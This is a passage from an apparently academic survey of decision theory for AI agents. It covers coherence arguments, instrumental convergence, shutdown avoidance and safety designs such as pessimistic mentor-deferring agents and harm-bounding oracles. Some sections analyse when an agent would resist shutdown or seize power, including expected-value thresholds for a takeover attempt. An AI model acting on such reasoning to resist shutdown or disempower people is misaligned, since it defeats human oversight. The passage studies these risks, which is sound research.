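The agent prefers server A to server B because A is faster and has more memory, B to C because B is faster and more reliable, and C to A because C has more memory and is more reliable. Its preferences form a cycle. If the agent starts with A and will pay \$1 for any swap it prefers, a dealer can trade it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent then has its original server back and is \$3 poorer, and after 100 rounds it has lost \$300.

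An agent that looks ahead would avoid this money pump. It can predict that if it accepts the second trade and gets B, it will then pay to swap B for A. It prefers C to A, so it stops after the first trade, having paid only \$1. Philosophers have designed more complicated money pumps that also work on agents that look ahead. The safest solution is to remove the cycle from the agent's preferences, for example by giving each of the three qualities a weight and adding up the weighted scores.

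### Preferences with gaps

Removing cycles from an agent's preferences doesn't make it an expected utility maximizer. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that every agent must either maximize expected utility or pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative. The theorems people cite assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so that for any two options, it prefers one or finds them equally good. Savage's theorem derives expected utility from axioms that don't involve exploitation.

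An agent with incomplete preferences can still make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose an agent cannot rank a fast server against a reliable one, even when one of them costs \$1 more. It has the fast server, swaps it for the reliable one, and then pays \$1 to swap back. Its preferences allowed both trades, but it ends up with the same server and \$1 less.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, it may not now take the fast server at a cost of \$1, because it gave up the same server when it could have kept it for free. Sami Petersen has formalized such a rule and argues that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

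One objection is that the rule makes an agent's choices depend on its past. Two agents with the same server and the same preferences may have to choose differently because one of them turned down an option yesterday. Elga raised a similar objection to imprecise credences. This may be a good objection to the rule as an account of ideal rationality, but it doesn't support the coherence argument, which depends on showing that the agent loses something. An engineer can easily give an agent a record of the options it has refused.

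Another objection is that the agent will gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, because each refusal limits what it may do later. But the rule still leaves the agent some freedom. After moving to the reliable server, it may refuse an offer of \$1 to go back to the fast one. An agent that found the two servers equally good would have to accept. Some researchers hope to use incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

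### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah raises a different problem: any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to all others. Likewise, if the agent with cyclic preferences gives the highest utility to a history in which it pays the dealer for three swaps, then making those swaps gets it the outcome it values most.

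The lost \$3 is a mistake only if we assume that the agent cares about servers and money and not about the order in which it trades them. So the coherence argument depends on an assumption about the agent's goals. Without that assumption, step 3 is true of every agent and can't be used to predict what an agent will do. Step 4 then fails, because the twitching robot has no use for resources beyond what it needs to keep twitching.

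A utility function over whole histories can also describe an agent that people would want. It could assign 1 to every history in which the agent stops whenever its user tells it to, and 0 to the rest. An agent that maximized this function would obey the axioms and stop when told, though it might try to influence whether anyone told it to.

Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that they never had twitching robots in mind. Companies want agents that achieve results, such as profits or working software, and they train them by rewarding those results. This may well produce agents that care mainly about outcomes in the world, but theorems about preferences cannot establish that it does. The claim needs evidence about training.

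### How much consistency an agent needs

Even an agent that cares about outcomes doesn't need all its preferences to be consistent. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that avoiding exploitation may require only local consistency. For example, if an agent's preferences form a cycle among three servers that nobody sells any more, it won't lose money because of that cycle. Savage's axioms, by contrast, require consistent preferences among all acts, including impossible ones.

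Repairing an inconsistency also costs money. If finding and removing a cycle takes \$500 of computing, and the agent expects to lose \$3 a year to the cycle, the agent should leave it alone. A cheaper defence might be to stop trading with anyone who has taken its money twice.

The strongest reply is that the pressure to be consistent grows as agents become more capable and do more. An agent that handles a company's money will meet people and other AI agents who look for its mistakes. Every loss lowers its score in training or gives its owner a reason to replace it. Over time, this should make such agents consistent in many of the situations where they can lose something their trainers measure.

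That seems right, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than step 3. Training removes only the losses that affect the score. It can also make an agent follow a rule consistently, if the score depends on doing so. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats agents as expected utility maximizers because that is the standard assumption, but remains sceptical of the argument that selection against sure losses will produce them.

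The critics also have not shown that agents won't seek power. An agent that makes plans and wants them to succeed may have a use for money and computers even if its preferences have gaps and cycles. Step 4 could therefore be true even if the first three steps fail.

### When a better act gets the same score

A more technical difficulty concerns dominance. One act dominates another if its consequence is at least as good in every state, and better throughout some event to which the person gives positive probability. Shuo Li and Jingni Yang proved that Savage's version of expected utility theory doesn't always rank the dominating act higher, though most defenders of expected utility theory assume that the theory does. Li explains the proof in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026).

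*Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) illustrates the problem with a simple lottery that draws one positive whole number, with every number equally likely. The probability of drawing an even number is 1/2, and the probability of drawing a multiple of seven is 1/7. Each single number must have probability zero, since infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

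Let act $f$ pay $1/n$ dollars if the number is $n$, while act $g$ always pays nothing. Then $f$ is better in every state. To find its expected utility, count each dollar as one unit and pick any whole number $k$. The chance that the draw is $k$ or lower is zero, and above $k$ the act pays less than $1/k$. Therefore

$$0\le EU(f)\le P(n\le k)\times1+P(n>k)\times\frac1k=\frac1k.$$

This holds however large $k$ is, so $f$ and $g$ both have an expected utility of zero. An agent that maximizes expected utility would be indifferent between them.

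The lottery is possible only because its probabilities are finitely additive but not countably additive. Under finite additivity, the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this rule to infinite sequences of events. The lottery breaks the extended rule because each number has probability zero, so the probabilities sum to zero, yet some number is certain to come up.

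Savage's axioms make it possible to split any event with positive probability into two equally likely halves. A single state can't be split, so its probability must be zero. If there are only as many states as whole numbers, countable additivity would then make the probability of the whole world zero instead of one. If there are more states, a similar conflict arises under some extra assumptions about infinite sets, because Savage assigns a probability to every set of states. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) say that his theorem requires abandoning countable additivity.

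Stinchcombe and others had already found examples of this problem. Li and Yang's theorem shows that it is unavoidable if consequences can take any value in some range of numbers. In that case, every set of preferences that satisfies Savage's axioms ranks some act as equal to another act that dominates it. When there are more states than whole numbers, the proof needs an additional assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility.

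The axioms still rule out many bad choices. Baccelli and Hartmann show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that two of the axioms are each equivalent to a dominance condition. These two are the formal version of the sure-thing principle and the requirement to rank consequences the same way in every state. Ties like the one above arise only with acts that have infinitely many different consequences, in which the better act's advantage shrinks towards zero.

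Finite additivity can also cost an agent money, as in a money pump that Stinchcombe takes from Ernest Adams. An agent thinks there is an even chance that a number comes from the lottery above. Otherwise, it thinks, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Overall, it gives the numbers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the whole series adds up to only 1/2. For each number, someone offers it a bet. The bet on 1 pays it 25 cents for certain but costs it 90 cents if the number is 1, so the agent expects to gain 2.5 cents. The bet on 2 pays 12.5 cents and again costs 90 cents if the agent loses, for an expected gain of 1.25 cents. Every bet in the series is attractive in this way. If the agent takes them all, it collects 50 cents and then has to pay 90 cents whichever number comes up. (Savage's axioms would not give a single number a positive probability,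 but splitting each number into finer states fixes this without changing the bets.)

An agent can maximize expected utility and still accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. This requires infinitely many bets, and no real agent can accept that many.

Requiring countable additivity prevents both problems. If one act is never worse than another, and is better throughout an event with positive probability, then it is better by at least some fixed positive amount with positive probability, so its expected utility is higher. However, some sets of states then have no probability, and the theory cannot evaluate acts that depend on them. Stinchcombe notes that this restriction still allows an act's consequence to be changed at any single state, and rules out only some ways of choosing consequences for all the states together.

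Li would rather keep Savage's full set of acts, because a general AI agent should be able to evaluate every act. This is not a strong reason, since a machine with finite memory can't describe most of them. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper on the same kind of result, lists several other ways to block the result, such as adding dominance as a separate axiom or restricting the possible consequences. So anyone who relies on dominance in the coherence argument has to say which extra principle guarantees it. The assumption of complete preferences matters much more for AI agents, because a real agent can easily have gaps in its preferences but will never face an infinite lottery.

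### Whether most goals lead to power

The fourth step of the argument needs to distinguish between power being useful to an agent and the agent wanting it enough to disempower humanity permanently, which a takeover would require. People often miss this distinction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

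Several researchers have tried to prove that seeking power would help an agent achieve most goals. For example, an agent might face two doors. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a room where it can choose among three outcomes. If we draw the utilities of all four outcomes at random from the same distribution, the best one is behind the second door 75% of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021 and suggested that agents would tend to avoid shutdown and accumulate resources.

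Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the room still has three, the same method predicts that the agent will choose Dreamland 99.7% of the time. Telling agents about Dreamland would then solve the shutdown problem. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all those states alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents want. The lists of steps to catastrophe had the same weakness, since the answer depended on how finely someone divided the steps.

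Tarsney defends a more careful version. He also draws the agent's utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome, no utility function ruled out and no chance that the agent is indifferent to everything. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one option makes available everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option expands the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

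Most real choices aren't like that, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent would probably choose. For example, suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. Under the first option, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Under the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

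| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each agent wants a different kind of power, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about its goals.

The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent could get nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted. It would still have to compare the expected value of trying to seize power with what it expects otherwise. If a failed attempt is worth 0 and complete success is worth 1, an agent that expects 0.3 from cooperating with people should try to seize power if its chance of success is above 30%, while an agent that expects 0.95 should try only if its chance is above 95%. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence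 about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assumes random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Before we learn anything about her, our estimate of how much she likes a world is the same for every possible world. She is as likely to like a world more than we estimate as to like it less by the same amount, and learning how much she likes one world doesn't change our estimates for the others. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two.

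When the agent has three or more acts to choose from, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples, she has a 38% probability of choosing the act that leaves least to chance and a 29% probability of choosing the one that leaves most. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that give her more choices later and towards keeping her current desires, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

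Tarsney and Gallow differ mainly because they let an agent care about different things. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, so two paths to the same outcome are equally good. Gallow's agent, Sia, faces what he calls a grand-world decision, adapting Savage's term, in which each world includes the act that led to it. No act can then lead to every world that another act can, so Tarsney's clearest results don't apply. Sia can also have preferences about acts. For example, she might want to calculate the digits of π and hate interrupting that work to conquer anyone. Tarsney leaves such preferences for later work, but suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it.

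Gallow's results are less comforting than they sound, because he also proves that in a one-off grand-world decision with $n$ acts, Sia's probability of choosing any particular act is at least $1/2^{n-1}$. If there are three acts and one disempowers humanity, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing it. The guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2% with ten acts, but anyone who really expected random desires should still be very worried about building Sia. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

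Nobody draws an AI system's goals at random, though. Gallow accepts that training an agent for a task may make it likely to want to do that task, but sets the point aside, while Thorstad relies on it. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that the model could identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do when a harmful action helped it succeed. The formal results can show which goals would make power attractive, but not which goals training produces.

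### Limits of the theory and limits of the agent

Naudé uses Savage's distinction between small and large worlds to argue that using expected utility as a decision theory restricts AI to small worlds, so worries about alignment may lose some of their urgency. He would call the remaining problems safety issues. His premise was that every AI system in 2023 was narrow, including chatbots and search engines. Such systems had to plan their decisions in advance and could not leave them until a situation arose.

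The premise no longer holds, because people now use one language model to write software, analyse data and plan projects. Tarsney describes how developers build such models into agents that take an objective in ordinary language, make a plan, carry it out and revise it as they go. An agent that meets an unexpected error halfway through a task and finds another way to finish is crossing a bridge when it comes to it. Naudé also thought that the alignment problem would arise only if AI began to improve itself, which it could not do in 2023, but AI models now do some of the research that produces their successors.

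The argument had a flaw even in 2023. Even if expected utility theory is valid only in small worlds, engineers can put a small-world model into a machine that acts in a large world. For example, an agent that manages a building's electricity might have a model that includes only prices and temperatures. It could correctly maximize expected utility within that model by cutting the power to one floor for a night to save \$200, and ruin \$50,000 worth of samples in a laboratory freezer that the model leaves out.

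Heylighen (2026) makes a newer argument of the same type in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that the real world contains too many interacting variables for any physical computer to calculate a realistic utility function, and that this rules out instrumental convergence. He is right that no agent can do the full calculation, but an agent can see that extra computing time would help with the task at hand without knowing its exact value in every possible future. Similarly, chess programs protect their queens even though they can't calculate the value of every position.

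Both arguments rest on mistaking a failure of the theory for a property of the agent. An agent can be dangerous or safe whether or not it maximizes expected utility.

| | Little danger | Great danger |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected utility | An agent that values only winning at chess and can only make legal moves | An agent that wants only paperclips and controls enough factories to turn cities into them |
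| Does not maximize expected utility | The agent with the cycle, if all it can do is waste a small rental budget | A dictator who breaks Savage's axioms at Ellsberg's urn |

Ordinary people regularly violate the axioms of expected utility theory in experiments, and some people with equally imperfect preferences have become dictators. If an AI agent doesn't fit the theory, the coherence argument is no reason either to expect the agent to seek power or to trust it. Its behaviour may also be harder to predict, because nobody can use a single utility function to work out what it will do in a new situation.

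## Designing an agent whose model leaves out part of the world

The agent that ruined a laboratory's samples had a model that included prices and temperatures but no freezer. Its designers could add the freezer, but the model would still leave out other parts of the world. Yet most theorems about how well Bayesian agents learn assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers and that the agent gives it a probability above zero. This assumption is called realizability.

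### A coin whose bias is not on the list

Suppose an agent watches a coin and considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. It starts by giving each a probability of 1/2. In fact the coin is fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 30% hypothesis are

$$\frac{0.3^{50}\times0.7^{50}}{0.8^{50}\times0.2^{50}}=\left(\frac{0.21}{0.16}\right)^{50}\approx 800{,}000\text{ to }1.$$

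The agent is now almost certain that the coin lands tails 70% of the time. It will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, although the ticket is worth only 0.5, so it will lose 0.1 per ticket on average. More evidence makes the agent more certain but doesn't improve its bets. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it puts the odds in favor of the 70% hypothesis at about 10⁵⁹ to 1 and continues to buy tickets.

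A statistician would notice that something was wrong, because a coin that lands heads 30% of the time should give about 30 heads in 100 tosses, and 50 is more than four standard deviations too many. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, and the 80% hypothesis fits even worse. The agent would settle on 30% for any coin that lands heads less than about 56% of the time, and on 80% for any coin above that. Exactly at the boundary, its beliefs would swing back and forth forever. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists such oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and mistakes about averages and causes.

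Including the true hypothesis among those the agent considers solves the problem, even if the agent thinks it very unlikely. Suppose the agent also allows for a fair coin, but starts with odds of a million to one against it compared with the 30% hypothesis. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds against a fair coin fall to about 160 to 1. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, the odds are 37 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

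A Bayesian agent keeps one guarantee even without realizability. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the agent's total score never falls behind that of any hypothesis on its list by more than a fixed amount. That amount depends on the hypothesis's starting probability, and is one bit for a probability of 1/2. The agent with two hypotheses therefore predicts almost as well as the better one, but this is of little use if both predict badly. Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, makes a similar point in Savage's terms. A Bayesian can learn soundly from the information available in a small world, but that isn't enough to show that the learning is rational in a larger one.

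### Why an agent inside the world cannot model all of it

Nobody can list every way the world might be, though it is easy to list every possible bias of a coin. Demski and Garrabrant show why by comparing two agents. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change. A complete model of that environment would have to include every detail of Emmy, including the model itself, so it wouldn't fit in her head.

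A short description could still be complete in one sense, if it gave the true laws of physics and how the universe began. Emmy might know this but be able to work out only a few of the consequences, like a chess player who knows the rules but can't calculate how a perfect game ends. She still couldn't use Bayes' rule, because she would need to know how probable each hypothesis makes an observation, and she couldn't calculate that either.

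A model can also change the thing it describes. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, someone tries to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the construction crew sees the map and builds the road somewhere else, so any map will be wrong. People and other AI agents can likewise learn what an agent predicts they will do and then do something different.

Even when nobody is trying to be unpredictable, agents that learn about each other can run into what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the set may not belong to the set, and if one player uses such a strategy, the other player's assumption is false. Finding a broad and natural set that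 includes the strategies that learn to do well against all its members is still an open problem.

The computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton use the name "big world hypothesis" for the idea that the world is bigger than the agent. An agent that has no room for the optimal solution should keep adjusting an approximate one as its circumstances change. Earlier formal versions put an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead places the agent inside an environment that can run any program. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so it is always smaller than its environment,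 however large it grows.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning always scores lower than it could on a measure they call interactivity. Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but can be predicted from its past experience. The measure rewards continual adaptation, so this result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping a building warm, must go on learning forever. The point about size holds for any goal.

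### Putting every computable world on the list

AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the most ambitious attempt to leave nothing out. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and the last step is $m$, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

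$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that fit a given history. The bracketed term is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what might happen next and choose the best response, all the way to the last step, so AIXI plans ahead as thoroughly as Savage's idealized person.

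AIXI's hypotheses include a fair coin. If the shortest program that simulates a fair coin is 20 bits long, AIXI's total score for predicting the tosses will never fall more than about 20 bits behind that of a forecaster who knew from the start that the coin was fair. A similar guarantee holds for every predictor that a computer could run, whether or not the world is computable.

The known guarantees about AIXI's actions are weaker, and they do require realizability. AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its own prior, but Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial because it almost restates the definition. A modified version sometimes picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. This version eventually acts almost optimally in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could simulate,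 but only from the situation it has reached by then, and it may already have done irreversible damage.

AIXI's behaviour also depends on the choice of $U$, because a program that is short on one universal computer can be long on another, which changes its prior probability. Suppose AIXI receives a reward of 0.2 per step, and gives 90% probability to worlds in which trying anything new ends all rewards forever and 10% to worlds in which something new would give 1 per step. The expected reward from trying something new is only 0.1 per step, so AIXI never tries it. Both kinds of world produce the same observations as long as AIXI carries on as before, so nothing it observes will change these probabilities. With a different $U$, the probabilities might be the other way round, and AIXI would try something new at once.

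No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can work out for every program whether it will ever produce the next output. The same problem keeps AIXI out of its own hypotheses, which include only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's hypotheses, and guarantees that assume realizability no longer apply. Researchers have designed related agents that can include one another in their models by using a reflective oracle, which answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. But these agents also need unlimited computing power.

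### Planning for the worst transition

Instead of adding more hypotheses, a designer can make the existing ones less specific. A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, a set of distributions $\mathcal P(s,a)$ replaces the single distribution for state $s$ and action $a$, and the agent plans for the worst member of the set. If $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation

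$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

For example, a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns 10 a day but has a 2% to 20% chance of permanently wrecking the robot at the end of each day. Driving slowly earns 6 a day with a 1% chance of wrecking it. A wrecked robot earns nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A robot that earns $r$ a day and has a daily chance $p$ of being wrecked is worth $r/(1-0.9(1-p))$. Always driving slowly is therefore worth 55.0. Always driving fast is worth 69.0 if the risk is 5% but only 35.7 if it is 20%.

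An ordinary agent whose best estimate of the risk of driving fast is 5% will drive fast, while a robust agent will drive slowly. The robust agent has an expected value of at least 55.0 as long as the true risks, which may change from day to day, stay within their ranges. But it gives up 14 units of value if the risk of driving fast really is 5%. Driving fast is the better choice whenever that risk is below about 9%.

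A computer can solve the equation quickly when there are few states and the sets have simple shapes, but finding the right sets is harder. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that this approach needs reasonably accurate transition probabilities for every state, and that getting them means visiting the failure states the agent is supposed to avoid. For example, finding out that the risk is at most 20% would mean wrecking a few robots. Many researchers avoid this problem by training the agent in a simulator and assuming that reality lies within a fixed distance of it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, want agents that can learn directly from the real world, because a good enough simulator may not exist.

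### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborators have been developing infra-Bayesianism since 2020. It lets an agent learn which credal sets are right. Each hypothesis gives a credal set for every action and leaves open how the environment selects a distribution from that set. Such a hypothesis can be true without describing the environment completely, so realizability becomes a much weaker assumption.

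Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with an algorithm that controls a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and other drivers cross both routes. The algorithm assumes that the expected numbers of leisure trips and crossing trips are constant. It makes no assumption about how the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. It has to learn these two numbers and find the light timings that minimize waiting under the worst division of leisure trips.

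Researchers judge these algorithms by a version of regret. Let $h^*(x)$ be the true credal set for action $x$, and let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward that someone who knew all these sets could guarantee in each round. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$R_T=T\,V^*-E\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr],\qquad V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_P[r].$$

This is an easier standard than the best reward available in hindsight, and Kosoy describes it as a tradeoff for making weaker assumptions. She proved that an agent can keep its regret over $T$ rounds from growing faster than about $\sqrt T$ when the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure. Ignoring constants, a regret of $\sqrt T$ is 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million, so the agent eventually does almost as well as if it had known the truth.

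Appel and Kosoy improved the bound for hypotheses with many dimensions and extended the theory to robust Markov decision processes that restart after a fixed number of steps. With $H$ steps per episode, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes, they proved a bound of about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. After a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm could take far too long to run.

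Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that achieves about $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. It uses an ellipsoid to estimate which average outcomes are possible. It chooses the action whose worst outcome is best by that estimate, repeats the action until the results stray too far from the ellipsoid, and then enlarges the ellipsoid to fit them. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The human authors had mostly proved a weaker bound of $T^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to $\sqrt T$, which is the best any algorithm can achieve, apart from logarithmic factors.

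The result covers only problems with linear constraints in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, a generalized triangle that can represent the probabilities of several discrete events, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope. An agent in the real world can't assume that its possible actions and outcomes will form balls.

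### Updating without abandoning a good plan

As described earlier, a maxmin decision maker refuses a bet that wins \$15 on heads and loses \$10 on tails after hearing that the coin matches a ball from an urn with an unknown proportion $b$ of black balls. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this mistake because they also consider what their plan would have earned if the news had been different.

Suppose the agent had planned to accept the bet whatever it heard. The cases where coin and ball don't match contribute $7.5-12.5b$ dollars to the plan's expected value. When the agent hears that they do match, accepting the bet adds $12.5b-5$ dollars, bringing the total to \$2.50 whatever $b$ is. Refusing leaves only $7.5-12.5b$ dollars, which could be as low as −\$5. The agent therefore accepts the bet, as it planned to. The rule is thus a practical form of "look before you leap" for agents with imprecise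 probabilities.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind and tests it on a game with two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 unit 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance (1%, the regret figures imply) of losing the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case, whereas the ordinary Bayesian agents start with a definite probability.

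| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which is a harder standard than $V^*$. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that a bad prior causes, but in a mostly safe setting its regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with a good prior. The levers differ by 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse lever 99 times. The test provides little evidence about missing hypotheses, because both kinds of agent included the risky world among their hypotheses.

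### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent that starts with an ordinary Bayesian prior over a list of world models. At each step it takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. If its four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, it plans with the first three, which cover 97%. Suppose a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under those models and a familiar plan is worth 0.5 under each. The agent chooses the familiar plan because its lowest value is higher.

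An agent this cautious would rarely try anything, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human. It randomly picks a world model and a guess about the mentor's policy, according to their probabilities. If the guessed policy would do better in that world model than the agent's own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action and the agent learns from the results.

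Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of its asking for help approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event in a broad class chosen in advance, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never be the first to cause the event. They don't need to know how to describe the event. This makes the theorem attractive for preventing a takeover, which would be unprecedented and which nobody can define precisely.

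The theorems assume that the true world is on the agent's list and that the mentor's policy is on a second list. Cohen and Hutter weaken the first assumption by letting the list include every world that a computer could simulate with random numbers, but this makes the agent's calculations intractable. With a shorter list, pessimism may not help. In the coin example, the agent gives the 30% hypothesis a probability of more than 99.999% after 100 tosses. A 95% pessimistic agent would therefore ignore the 80% hypothesis and pay 0.6 for the ticket, as an ordinary Bayesian would.

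### Cautious bounds on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose checking an agent's actions from outside, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). A separate system considers many theories of the world and blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. It doesn't know which theory is true, but it can use the fact that a true theory is unlikely to lose much credibility. If the true theory $i^*$ starts with probability $P(i^*)$, the chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$. So with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the following bound holds at every step and for every action:

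$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*)\le\max_i\frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

This holds because the maximum on the right includes an entry for the true theory. As long as the true theory's probability is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, that entry is at least the true probability of harm, and so is the maximum.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the true theory started at 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, so the denominator is 0.0005. If another theory still has a probability of 0.2% and predicts a 50% chance of harm, the bound is at least 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A system that allows a risk of up to 1% would have to block the action until that other theory fell to 0.001%. A second bound drops theories that have become very improbable, with the cutoff set so that the chance of ever dropping the true theory is at most $\delta$. It then uses the highest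 probability of harm among the remaining theories. In this example, the second bound would stay at 50% or more until the other theory fell below about 0.05%.

Nobody knows $P(i^*)$, the prior probability the system gave the true theory, so designers have to guess it. If they guess too high, the bound can fail. If the true theory isn't among those the system considers, $P(i^*)$ is zero and there is no bound. The system also has to keep track of every theory's probability and its prediction of harm, which takes a lot of computation when the theories are detailed enough to be useful.

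### Treating missing probability as ignorance

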